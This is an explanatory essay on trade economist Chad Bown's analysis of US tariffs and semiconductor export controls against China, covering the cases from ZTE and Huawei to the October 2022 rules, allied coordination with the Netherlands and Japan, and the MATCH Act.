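# Chad Bown on the history and economics of US semiconductor export controls

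## Chad Bown's work and the chip industry he writes about

Chad Bown is a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research institute in Washington. Since 2018 he has written about the trade conflict between the United States and China, including American limits on selling semiconductors (chips) to Chinese companies. Bown thinks such limits can be the right response to a real security threat, but that they fail when the United States acts without the other countries that make the same goods. Chinese companies then buy from those countries, and American firms lose sales with no gain in security. He thinks the limits can even backfire if foreign customers decide that American suppliers are unreliable and look for others.

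Bown worked on tariffs and trade law before he turned to chips. According to his *Curriculum Vita* (2026), he earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1999 and then taught at Brandeis University, where he wrote mostly about import duties and disputes between governments at the World Trade Organization. He worked at the World Bank from 2009 to 2016 and served in 2010–11 as a senior economist on President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. He joined the Peterson Institute in 2016. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020) is his long history of the chip industry's trade fights.

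From January 2024 to January 2025, Bown was on leave from the institute as chief economist of the State Department. President Biden's best-known chip measure, the October 2022 restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, came before Bown joined, but the administration decided its last measures while he was there. Officials are seldom free to criticise their own government in print, so what Bown wrote before and after that year is the better guide to his own view. His article with Dan Wang on chips and industrial policy is harder to judge because it appeared in the fall of 2024, while he was in government. Bown is also not a detached observer of the decisions made in 2024, whatever part he had in them.

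### The running records

Bown also keeps running records of the US and Chinese governments' trade actions. His oldest record of the trade war is a timeline that he and his colleague Melina Kolb started in late March 2018. Bown (2021) explains in *The US-China Trade War and Phase One Agreement* that President Trump had just announced one set of tariffs on China when China retaliated against a different set, on steel and aluminium, and Bown feared that people would soon lose track of who was responding to whom. He ended that timeline in January 2025 and began a second one the next month, for Trump's second term.

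Economists need a list of dates to find out who pays for a tariff, because they compare prices in the months before and after it took effect. In 2018 and 2019 the tweet, the formal announcement and the actual duty often came weeks apart, and sometimes the duty never came. Headline amounts were also unreliable. In the spring of 2018 Trump spoke of tariffs on $60 billion of Chinese goods, his administration then announced $50 billion, and the products on its list came to $45.7 billion of imports in the previous year's data.

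A second record, the tariff chart, tracks the average tariffs the United States and China charge each other. Bown weights the tariff on each product by how much of that product the exporting country sells to the rest of the world. Weighting by the importing country's purchases would give no weight to a tariff high enough to stop imports. Suppose a country imports equal amounts of shoes and toys, then puts a 100 percent tariff on shoes and none on toys, and shoe imports cease. The import-weighted average is zero. If the exporter's sales to the rest of the world are half shoes and half toys, Bown's method gives an average of 50 percent, which is closer to the truth. Measured this way, the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 3 percent before the trade war to over 19 percent by January 2021, while the average Chinese tariff on American goods rose from 8 percent to more than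 20 percent.

The third record covered the Phase One agreement, in force from February 2020, under which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The agreement set only year-end targets. Bown divided them into monthly targets and compared these with actual trade, publishing updates every month from May 2020 to March 2022. Fortune (2020) used his figures in an October article, which reported that through August China had bought $9.6 billion of farm goods against a prorated target of $22.3 billion, and $33.2 billion of manufactured goods against $55.4 billion. A few days later Fortune reported that his tracker was widely regarded as the most authoritative one. Because the monthly targets were Bown's own, China did not break the agreement by being behind them in August. It ended 2020 more than 40 percent short of its target for goods.

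### The podcast and the book

Bown created the podcast *Trade Talks* in 2017 with Soumaya Keynes, then a journalist at *The Economist* and now a columnist at the *Financial Times*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The definitive guide to trade wars just dropped*, reports that Keynes tried out several co-hosts and settled on Bown after a colleague told her of having "lost the will to live" by the end of the pilot with him. They hosted it together until October 2021. Bown has hosted it alone since, although Keynes returned in April 2025 for what was billed as an emergency episode on Trump's new tariffs.

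Several episodes deal with chips. In December 2020 the guest was Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under Obama. According to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Speaks with Trade Talks for Podcast on US Export Control* (2020), a notice from Wolf's law firm, he explained what it means for a company to be placed on the government's Entity List. The department added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list that month. Wolf returned two years later to discuss the October 2022 controls, as Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Discusses Export Controls and Chinese Semiconductor Co's on 'Trade Talks'* (2022) records. In *America's semiconductor policy and the AI race with China* (2026), Bown talked for nearly an hour with Dan Kim, former chief economist of the federal programme that subsidises American chip factories. Bown thanks both Wolf and Kim in the 2020 paper, so the podcast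 gives some idea of whom he consults.

Bown and Keynes later wrote a book for general readers, *How to Win a Trade War* (May 2026). The title reflects a change of mind. In an interview with EconoFact, also titled *How to Win a Trade War* (2026), Keynes said that ten years earlier they would have told people that nobody wins a trade war and that the best strategy is not to fight. They now think China's conduct means that not fighting is no longer an option. Van Heuvelen (2026), in *Inside a Trade War*, a review for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, notes their regret that the multilateral rules they used to advocate no longer have the backing to prevent conflict. Bown is now readier to fight a trade war than readers who know only his 2018 to 2021 papers would expect.

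### The legal tools

Bown's history covers tariffs and export controls. A tariff is a tax on imported goods. An export control forbids selling a product, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so.

The Commerce Department runs the American controls on chips and can target them in several ways. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. A denial order cuts a named company off from goods subject to American export rules as a penalty for violating those rules. Both mainly affect what American suppliers sell. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so a Taiwanese company making a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need permission from the US government.

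On the import side, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows duties in response to another country's unfair trade practices. The American chip industry invoked it against Japan in 1985. The Section 301 tariffs on China began in July 2018, and chips were among the first goods covered, this time against the industry's wishes. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows duties on the grounds that imports threaten national security. Trump used it in March 2018 to impose duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. Those duties fell mostly on allies, since earlier American tariffs had already shut out most Chinese steel and aluminium.

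### From design software to finished chip

The reach of the foreign direct product rule depends on who supplies what to chip factories. Bown's 2020 paper goes through the supply chain step by step. Its market shares are from around 2020, and some are based on data a year or two older.

Engineers first design a chip with specialised software known as electronic design automation. Three US-based firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, supplied about 85 percent of the world market for this software. (Mentor had belonged to Germany's Siemens since 2017 but kept its headquarters in Oregon.) Some companies that design chips also manufacture them, as Intel, Micron and Samsung do. Others, such as Qualcomm, Nvidia and Broadcom, are called "fabless" because they own no factories, or "fabs". American companies had 65 percent of fabless sales in 2019.

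A fabless firm sends its design to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which the Taiwanese government helped start in 1987 with $100 million, pioneered this model. A leading-edge factory costs more than $10 billion, which most design firms cannot afford, but a foundry can spread that cost over many customers.

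The foundry in turn buys its machines. Three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, held over 40 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan together held roughly another third. ASML had 75 percent of sales in lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Its lithography machines reportedly cost more than $120 million each. Factories also need specialised chemicals, many of them from Japan.

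Packaging, the last step, is done mostly in Asia. Workers and machines test the finished wafer, cut it into chips and encase them. This step needs the most labour and was the first that American firms moved abroad, when Fairchild Semiconductor sent it to Hong Kong in 1961. It brings in only about 6 percent of the industry's revenue.

Six of the ten largest chip companies by sales in 2020 were American, yet less than 15 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity was in the United States. American trade policy played some part in bringing Asian manufacturers into the industry. In 1986 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to restrain its chip exports. Memory chips became scarce and expensive, and Samsung and other Korean firms filled the gap, followed by firms in Taiwan. Bown says only that the shortage "arguably" sped up their entry. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from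 roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, although a change in customs categories between those years makes the comparison rough.

### Why the shares give Washington leverage abroad

With less than 15 percent of chipmaking capacity, the United States has limited leverage from an ordinary export control. American exporters supplied just 5 percent of China's chip imports, far less than Taiwan or South Korea. Yet sales to Chinese companies brought in more than a fifth of the US chip industry's revenue. Part of the gap arises because customs statistics count exports by where they ship from. When TSMC makes a Qualcomm chip in Taiwan and ships it to a phone factory in China, Qualcomm earns the money but the chip counts as a Taiwanese export. A control that covers only shipments from the United States does not apply to that chip.

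A foundry in Taiwan or South Korea needs every kind of machine on its line, and one missing type is enough to stop production. The Californian firms' combined 40 percent share therefore understates how much foundries depend on them. Industry analysts whom Bown cites found four kinds of equipment in which a single company had more than half of the world market. ASML led in lithography, Applied Materials in machines that deposit material on the wafer, Lam Research in machines that etch it, and KLA in machines that check the result.

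The foreign direct product rule uses that position to limit whom foreign chipmakers can supply. A chipmaker that uses American tools must stop supplying any company the Commerce Department has named, or find its tools elsewhere. American officials bet that chipmakers would give up the customer, and in 2020 they applied the rule to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment.

The threat works only as long as buying equipment and software elsewhere is a bad option. American toolmakers worried from the start that foreign substitutes would emerge, and Bown closes the 2020 paper by asking how long it would take foreign chipmakers to "design out" American equipment and software, and at what cost. By his figures, the software looks harder to replace, since companies other than the three firms hold only 15 percent of the market. But market share reflects what customers buy while American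 products are available, so it is a poor guide to how fast a rival would grow if they were cut off.

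## How chip controls began: Bown's history from ZTE to SMIC

Bown's 2020 paper compares two trade conflicts. In the 1980s, American chipmakers asked their government to act against Japan. From 2018, the government acted against China, and the chipmakers objected. Bown argues that their position changed because the industry had come to depend on foreign factories and Chinese customers.

### The fight the industry asked for

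Intel and four other chipmakers founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977, when Japanese firms were entering the American market. In June 1985, during a slump, the association filed a petition under Section 301. It complained mainly that American firms still had little more than 10 percent of the Japanese market, although Japan had removed its quotas and cut its tariffs. It also accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Micron, Intel and others brought dumping cases over memory chips, and the Reagan administration, unusually, started one itself.

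The two governments settled in July 1986. Japanese firms agreed to limit their sales in the United States, and the Japanese government promised to deal with dumping in other countries. In a secret side letter, which Bown calls vaguely worded, Japan acknowledged that American firms expected to reach 20 percent of its market within five years. Washington enforced this as a target. In April 1987 it put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions. It gave lack of market access as the reason for the tariffs on $165 million of those goods and kept those tariffs until 1991, when the American share neared 20 percent.

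The chipmakers got most of what they wanted, but American computer makers faced higher chip prices, and some Japanese chipmakers spent their extra profits on research and new factories. The Korean and Taiwanese firms that filled the gap in supply became the American chipmakers' next rivals. Samsung had entered the memory business in 1983 with technology licensed from Micron, and by 1992 Micron was asking for duties against Samsung.

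American makers of chip equipment opposed the 1985 petition because Japanese factories were placing orders and American ones were not. Toolmakers objected for much the same reason in 2020, when their customers were in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

### Tariffs on the industry's own chips

By 2018 a US tariff was less powerful because the US share of the world's chip imports had shrunk, from 27 percent in 1995 to only 5 percent in 2019, while China's share rose from 1 percent to 23 percent. American chip companies also had far more to lose from a trade conflict, since over a third of their revenue came from companies in China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) put their 2017 sales there at $66.4 billion, about half of the Chinese market.

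The Trump administration opened its Section 301 investigation in August 2017 without waiting for a petition. It accused China of forcing foreign companies into joint ventures to get their technology, and of industrial espionage. The chip industry shared these complaints but opposed the remedy, a 25 percent tariff on a list of Chinese goods that included chips.

Bown dates the chip tariffs to July 2018, which looks slightly early. On 20 July, chipmakers were still asking the government to take chips off a second list, which took effect on 23 August. The July list did affect the industry's supplies, and SEMI (2018), the equipment makers' association, objected that it covered test equipment and spare parts.

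They explained in their filing why they saw the tariff as a tax on themselves. Chinese-owned companies sold almost no chips to the United States. A typical chip arriving from China had been designed in America, and often made there, then sent to China for packaging, which added about 10 percent of its value. By the association's count, American companies shipping to themselves accounted for nearly 60 percent of chip imports from China. The census category behind that figure also includes foreign companies supplying their own American subsidiaries, so the true share is uncertain. The proposed duties covered $3.6 billion of chips and $2.7 billion of related goods.

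China answered with tariffs of its own but spared integrated circuits and chipmaking machines. It taxed only simpler "discrete" chips, which made up about a tenth of American firms' exports to China in that sector. Beijing evidently did not want to raise the price of inputs its own factories needed.

### ZTE

Export controls entered the dispute in April 2018, before any of these tariffs took effect. The year before, ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, had agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and for misleading investigators. The settlement included a seven-year denial order, suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce activated the order on 15 April because, according to its announcement, *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE had paid full bonuses to employees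 it claimed to have disciplined. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

The department said the order had nothing to do with trade disputes. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because China was losing too many jobs. He told the department to settle, and a new agreement took effect in July. Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, objects that the president had turned a legal decision into a bargaining tool. The case against ZTE had begun under Obama, and most people had regarded it as routine until Trump intervened.

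The order's direct harm to American business was brief. Shares in Qualcomm and Acacia Communications, two of ZTE's suppliers, fell when investors realised that ZTE might have to stop buying from them. Bown is more worried that the order may have encouraged the Chinese government to spend more on Chinese chipmakers, by showing that Washington could endanger one of China's largest companies within weeks. The reversal also gave foreign governments a reason to doubt later American claims that a control was purely about law or security.

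### Huawei and the route through Taiwan

Huawei was a much larger target. In 2019 it had about a fifth of the world's smartphone market and 27.5 percent of the market for 5G base stations, the radio equipment of the newest mobile networks. American officials feared that Chinese law could compel Huawei to hand over data passing through its equipment. They also feared that badly written software left its networks open to hackers, and a British oversight board reported in 2019 having no confidence in Huawei's ability to fix such problems. Bown accepts that the threat was real and points out that the United States had few other options, because it had no base-station maker of its own to promote instead.

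The Justice Department indicted Huawei in January 2019 for fraud, sanctions violations and other offences. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in May and added more of its affiliates in August. The listing covered chips shipped from the United States, as well as American design software used by Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon.

Bown thinks this first control was too broad because it stopped sales of chips for phones, which brought in more than half of Huawei's revenue and were not the security problem. He also thinks it was too narrow, because Huawei could still buy from Samsung in South Korea or have TSMC make its chips in Taiwan. The chipmakers' association reported in July 2020 that a base station needed more than 50 critical kinds of chip and that only three might be hard to find outside the United States. The association had an interest in that finding,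 but Huawei did keep buying abroad. The 2019 listing also never fully cut Huawei off from American suppliers, because the Commerce Department gave them a temporary general licence, which it extended five times before letting it lapse in August 2020.

Early in 2020 the administration considered using controls on chipmaking machines to stop Huawei from getting chips made abroad. When the press reported the plan in February, Trump tweeted that the United States would not become a difficult place to buy from and dismissed the "always used National Security excuse". The chipmakers' association applauded him. In May the Commerce Department went ahead anyway and applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's foreign chipmakers, including TSMC and Samsung. It tightened the rule in August.

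The new rule hurt Huawei. In November the company announced the sale of its Honor phone business, which Bown reads as an implicit admission that the controls were working. But phones were the part of Huawei that worried officials least. In *The Missing Chips*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Bown (2021) still thought it was too early to say whether Huawei's sales of 5G equipment would fall enough to make the United States safer. He left open whether Washington had to cripple the whole company to keep phone profits from covering losses on networks.

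The measured cost to American toolmakers was small at first. SEMI said in the summer of 2020 that the May rule had already cost them $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei, the price of two or three advanced etching machines. The industry feared much larger losses later. A Boston Consulting Group study, commissioned by the chipmakers' association, estimated that American chip companies could eventually lose tens of billions of dollars a year if foreign customers turned away. They would then have less to spend on research, their next chips would be worse, and still more customers would leave. The estimate depends on many foreign companies choosing China over American suppliers, and in 2020 nobody could know whether they would.

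### SMIC

The administration next targeted SMIC, the Chinese foundry. The press reported in September 2020 that it might cut SMIC off from American equipment, designs and software, and the Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in December. Bown's paper appeared that month and covers the listing in only a few sentences, but he notes that Washington was now restricting Chinese chipmakers whether or not they sold to Huawei. The Huawei rules kept finished chips from one buyer, whereas limiting SMIC's equipment affects China's ability to make chips. SMIC and other Chinese firms had months of warning and used the time to stockpile.

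Bown ends the paper by asking whether the United States would have done better to let American firms sell China all but the most sophisticated chips while withholding the machines and software used to make chips. The firms would have kept the profits that pay for their research, and Chinese factories would have stayed behind. But he questions whether such a policy could have lasted through a long political conflict.

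### Did Washington act against the industry's wishes?

The record on tariffs supports Bown almost completely. Before the duties took effect, the chipmakers told the government in writing that the tariffs would hurt American firms and leave Chinese policy unchanged. They also objected to the export controls, though more cautiously. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Mounting U.S.−China Trade and Technology Tensions* (2019), issued weeks after the Huawei listing, urged both governments to return to negotiations.

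But the industry did want something done about China. In 2018 Micron sued the Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC in California, accusing them of stealing its trade secrets. By mid-2021 chipmakers were also seeking more than $50 billion in federal subsidies, arguing partly that the conflict threatened a third of their revenue. By 2020 the foreign chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix also took part in the association, and they too stood to lose Chinese customers. Bown is right that the government chose its methods against the industry's wishes, but the two shared many complaints about China.

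The industry's opposition is also weak evidence that the controls were mistaken. A company that loses a fifth of its sales will object whether or not the control is necessary. Bown's better argument against the 2019 listing is that Huawei could buy the same chips elsewhere, which would be true even if every American chipmaker had supported the policy.

### Phase One: buy more chips, but not these buyers

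While the Commerce Department was restricting sales to Huawei, American trade negotiators were working on the Phase One agreement, in which China promised to buy more American goods, including chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese companies most likely to buy those chips and equipment were the ones Washington was cutting off, a contradiction that Bown thought could not last.

Bown published the first year's results in early 2021 under the title *Anatomy of a Flop*. His journal article on the trade war gives the same figures. The 2020 shortfall was smallest in farm goods, at 18 percent, compared with 43 percent in manufactured goods and 60 percent in energy. Robert Lighthizer, who had negotiated the deal, told the Senate in June 2020 that the Peterson Institute's tracker used "a childish methodology". As Bown replies, the tracker added up official trade statistics, and the Census Bureau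 was soon publishing figures that agreed with it.

The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of 200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022) reports that, by Bown's final count, China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion in US goods and services it had promised to buy over the two years. It would have bought about $302 billion if it had matched its 2017 purchases in each year, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion.

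Bown gives several reasons, only some of which concern China's willingness to buy. He told Fortune in 2020 that the targets were "astronomical numbers" that few people had expected China to reach. American energy producers lacked the capacity to supply what the deal required, and according to a Bloomberg report he cites, they told the administration this only after it had signed. Both governments kept most of their tariffs, so Chinese duties still covered 58 percent of imports from the United States. Some damage from the earlier tariffs had also become permanent. Tesla sped up construction of its Shanghai factory, and BMW moved production of some models for Chinese buyers out of South Carolina. Boeing's sales collapsed after two crashes of its 737 MAX.

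The pandemic then stopped most travel, and with it much of the promised trade in services. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly bust* (2022) quotes Bown saying the pandemic "undermined any chance of success", though he does not treat it as the only cause. He estimated export losses from the whole trade war at $119 billion for 2018 to 2021.

Hsieh (2022) called China's failure to meet the targets a cause for celebration, because China could have met them only with the opaque, non-market methods that American firms had long complained about. Bown had noticed a similar problem with the deal, which let the Chinese government decide which importers were exempt from its tariffs, even though the US government's larger complaint was that the state ran too much of China's economy.

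Chips were an exception to the shortfall. The South China Morning Post's *US-China trade war* reports Bown's finding that American sales of chips and chipmaking equipment beat his estimated 2020 target by 27 percent. He based the estimate on their share of exports in 2017 because the agreement set no public target for chips. He thinks the purchases had little to do with the deal, because Huawei, SMIC and others were buying ahead of controls they expected.

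Stockpiling probably explains some of the buying, and press reports at the time described it. But annual sales figures don't show how much was stockpiling and how much was higher demand, and demand for electronics soared in 2020. China had also left most chips out of its retaliation, so they faced fewer obstacles than cars or soybeans did. Bown says only that stockpiling "likely" contributed. The case against crediting Phase One is stronger, because China fell far short of its targets for most other manufactured goods.

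### Did the trade war cause the chip shortage?

By May 2021 buyers were waiting 18 weeks for chips, four weeks longer than at any earlier peak, and car factories were idle. In *The Missing Chips*, Bown calls American trade policy one of the biggest culprits. He accepts the usual explanation that carmakers slashed their chip orders when the pandemic began, and by the time they wanted chips again, chipmakers were working at full capacity to supply people equipping home offices. Bad weather in Texas, a drought in Taiwan, and an earthquake and a fire in Japan slowed production further. But he also blames the 2018 tariffs and the hoarding that the export controls provoked.

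The tariffs are the weaker of the two. Bown shows that in 2020 the United States bought half as many chips from China as before the trade war, and that imports from elsewhere did not make up the difference. But the tariffs covered only about $3.6 billion of chips a year, and world sales were $412 billion in 2019. Even if half of the covered chips had vanished, the world would have lost less than half of one percent of its supply by value. Most of them probably did not vanish, since chips that American buyers no longer wanted at the higher price could be sold in other countries. Japan's carmakers were also short of chips, though American tariffs did not apply to their purchases. The tariffs may still have made things worse for particular American factories, because a car plant can stop for lack of an inexpensive part.

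Hoarding could have mattered more, because China buys so many chips and gets most of them from Taiwan and South Korea. Any chip that Huawei stockpiled was unavailable to other companies. But Bown doesn't estimate how many chips Chinese firms hoarded, and without that number there is no way to compare the effect of hoarding with that of the pandemic. He also doesn't discuss how the controls eased the shortage for other customers, whose orders foundries had room for once they stopped making chips for Huawei. His evidence makes it likely that trade policy worsened the shortage, but not that it was among the biggest causes. The surge in demand and the carmakers' cancelled orders explain more of the shortage, including why countries that had imposed no tariffs ran short at the same time.

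## Can the United States control chip exports alone?

Huawei kept buying chips in Asia after the United States restricted its American suppliers in 2019. In his 2020 paper *Export Controls*, Bown explains the general economics of when a control works and when it does harm.

### When a control is the best policy

Selling a chipmaking machine abroad may create a danger that neither the seller nor the buyer bears, because a hostile army may use the chips. Economists call such a harm a negative externality. Pollution is the usual example, and the usual advice is to act on whatever causes the harm. Here the cause is the export, so economists call restricting exports the "first-best" policy. A tax on making or using the machines would also fall on those that stay at home and do no harm. If the danger is large enough, Bown says, the first-best policy could even be a complete ban on exports.

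That reasoning depends on the ban keeping the machine from the buyer. An invented example shows what happens when it doesn't. A Chinese factory wants ten etching machines a year. An American company sells them for $5 million each, and a Japanese company sells one nearly as good for $5.5 million. If only the US government bans the sale, the factory buys all ten from Japan, pays $5 million more and makes much the same chips. The American company loses $50 million in sales. If it spends 15 percent of its revenue on research, it has $7.5 million less to develop its next machine, while its Japanese rival has more. If Japan also bans the sale, the factory gets no machines from either company.

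But if the Japanese company can build only four machines a year, the American ban keeps six machines from the factory until the Japanese company expands. So a country acting alone can still delay a buyer when foreign suppliers are short of capacity or their machines are much worse.

Bown gives the real example of jet engines, which the Trump administration considered stopping General Electric from selling to China in February 2020. Rolls-Royce would then have taken over that market unless Britain stopped its sales too. Congress had foreseen this problem and, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, told the administration to seek other countries' agreement to new controls on emerging technologies. Bown reads the act as saying that the United States should drop a control if other countries don't agree to it within three years, but the clause he quotes only lets officials decide after three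 years whether to keep it.

He also worries that companies will move research out of the United States to escape broad controls, or put off investing until they know what the rules will be. His evidence for the second is studies of import tariffs by economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, who found that uncertainty about access to foreign markets can reduce investment and exports. It is reasonable to expect export controls to have a similar effect, but those studies did not measure it.

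### Why allies suspect the motive

A government can also restrict exports when there is no threat. Bown imagines that the United States supplies a large share of the world's chipmaking machines and sells fewer of them abroad. More machines stay at home, so American chipmakers pay less for them, while foreign chipmakers such as TSMC pay more because machines are scarcer elsewhere. If chipmakers' costs fall with experience, the American firms also gain from producing more, and TSMC's costs rise as it produces less. Economists call this a beggar-thy-neighbour policy because one country gains at another's expense.

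American toolmakers lose more in this model than American chipmakers gain, so a government would need a political motive to favour the chipmakers. Allies cannot easily rule out such a motive, because the evidence for a security threat is often secret. Trump's national security tariffs on steel gave them more reason for suspicion.

The model explains allied distrust better than it describes the later controls on China. A ban on selling machines to Chinese factories leaves TSMC free to buy them and may even lower the price it pays. The allies' more practical complaint is that Washington asks their toolmakers to give up Chinese customers.

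### What COCOM could and could not do

*The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) uses COCOM as historical evidence. The United States and its allies founded COCOM in 1949 to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. It met in secret and was not based on a treaty. It kept lists of munitions, atomic energy goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Any member could veto the addition of a product.

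Unanimity was easy at first because Europe and Japan were recovering from the war and depended on American aid. By the 1980s they had leading manufacturers of their own and wanted to shorten the list of controlled products, while the United States wanted to lengthen it. Both suspected American officials of defining products so that the controls covered European and Japanese exports but not competing American ones. The Europeans were also neighbors of the Soviet bloc and had more trade to lose.

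In 1981 a Soviet importer approached the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine for equipment to cut and polish submarine propellers. Toshiba supplied the machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned defence contractor, helped calibrate them. The new propellers made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to detect. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. They were angry again the next year, when Japanese courts fined Toshiba just $15,000. The corporation had $17 billion in annual revenue. One estimate put the cost of new submarine-tracking technology at $8 billion.

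Bown uses the case to argue for cooperation, but it is poor evidence against acting alone, because the allies had an agreement and did not enforce it. Japan and Norway both belonged to COCOM, and the sale broke its rules. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) adds that Toshiba had turned the Soviets down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

Congress responded in 1988 with penalties for foreign companies that broke COCOM's rules, including possible bans on selling to the United States. Bown thinks this could have weakened COCOM, because an ally that expects severe penalties has less reason to put a new product on the list. This was never tested, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the members disbanded COCOM three years later.

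Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is weaker. It has 42 members, including Russia, and still needs unanimous consent to control a product. Its members wanted to keep weapons and related technology from rogue states and terrorists, so it was never aimed at China. Each government also decides for itself whether to approve a sale. In his 2020 paper, Bown adds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a chip may be an ordinary commodity by the time 42 governments agree to control it.

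### The October 2022 controls

The chip rules that the Biden administration issued on 7 October 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, the processors then most in demand for AI. The equipment rules cut off equipment supplies to Chinese factories making logic chips of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or newer, or advanced memory chips. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such factories.

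Acting alone was less of a problem for the chip rules than for the equipment rules. Nvidia is American, and the foreign direct product rule let Washington stop TSMC from making restricted chips for Chinese customers. But the equipment rules applied mainly to American machines, and China could also buy from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In his January 2023 essay, Bown warned that Dutch and Japanese firms could take the business American toolmakers had lost. He still called Biden's approach coherent, partly because sales to new subsidised factories could make up for some of that lost business.

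### What the Netherlands and Japan did next

The essay, published on 24 January 2023, described agreement with the Dutch and Japanese as elusive. Within days, the press reported that the three governments had reached a deal. In July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, without naming China. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML had never sent China its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print finer patterns.

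Bown was too pessimistic about the chances of a deal, but American officials evidently saw the problem as he did, since they were negotiating for what he said they needed. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Chinese firms used the months between the American and allied rules to stockpile DUV machines and other supplies.

The allied rules also left gaps. They did not cover some older DUV machines, so Washington restricted those on its own authority in October 2023. The Dutch government aligned its licensing with the US rules in September 2024, Reuters reported, and China accused the United States of coercing its allies. Servicing was another gap. In April 2024, Fortune reported that an American delegation was going to the Netherlands to press for tighter controls, including on maintenance of machines already in China. Two years later, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted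 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still service machines in Chinese factories, including models they could no longer sell there.

Better cooperation with allies would not have closed every gap in the controls, because some Chinese companies escaped the American rules too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the memory chipmaker CXMT was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment.

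China's progress shows how much the gaps in the controls mattered. SMIC used DUV machines to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in 2023 and later made 5-nanometre chips, though a smaller share of them worked than at TSMC. SMIC still could not buy EUV machines, because the Dutch government would not let ASML, the only supplier, sell them to China. This fits Bown's view that a control works when every supplier's government enforces it. But Washington had to persuade only one government to block EUV sales, and most controls are harder to coordinate.

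### The case for acting first

People who want tighter controls accept that the allies matter but disagree with Bown about how to get them to join. They can argue that if Washington had waited for consent in 2022, American toolmakers would have kept supplying China's most advanced factories during the negotiations. Washington acted first, and the Netherlands and Japan followed within a year. In 2024, the Dutch copied another rule the United States had already imposed alone. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress".

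Washington can apply that pressure because foreign machines contain American parts and software. If the Japanese etching machine in the invented example needs an American chip, the US government can claim authority over the machine's sale to China. A foreign product is normally exempt from American rules if its American content is below a set share of its value. For advanced lithography machines, the Biden administration cut that share to zero in October 2023. In December 2024 it claimed authority over other foreign chipmaking equipment containing even one American-controlled chip, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies.

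Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to suspend those exemptions until allied rules fully match American ones (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee). He calls equipment controls the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology contest with China, because advanced chips are critical to AI and military power and the machines that make them are unusually hard for China to copy. He thinks the controls have slowed China, but that gaps in the Dutch and Japanese rules still help its factories and take market share from American firms. Bown predicted that loss of market share, but he would try to persuade the allies, whereas McGuire would put more pressure on them.

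Waiting also has a drawback, because a machine sold during negotiations can make chips for many years, and some of those chips may train AI systems before the governments agree. Supporters of tighter controls consider this drawback serious. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, describes AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". Bown's point about the pace of chip technology supports their case, because an agreement that takes two years may come too late. But if the United States acts first, allies may still take another year to follow, as they did in 2023, and Chinese buyers will learn what to stockpile.

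The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, which supports the bill. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to extend its controls to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology. The bill would also restrict servicing. The Foundation for American Innovation, another supporter, calls the October 2022 equipment rules "necessary but not sufficient" because they applied mainly to American equipment and to named companies, which could buy through front companies.

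### How long can pressure on allies last?

Before the bill existed, Bown had already called extraterritorial controls, meaning American rules imposed on companies in other countries, "unsustainable" in an alliance of democracies. Dutch and Japanese leaders can sometimes blame Washington to avoid Chinese retaliation. But eventually they have to convince their own voters that losing the trade makes them safer, and an order from another government doesn't convince voters of that. Bown wants Washington to share intelligence so that allies can judge the threat themselves. He thinks this would also help stop American officials from "seeing threats that are not there".

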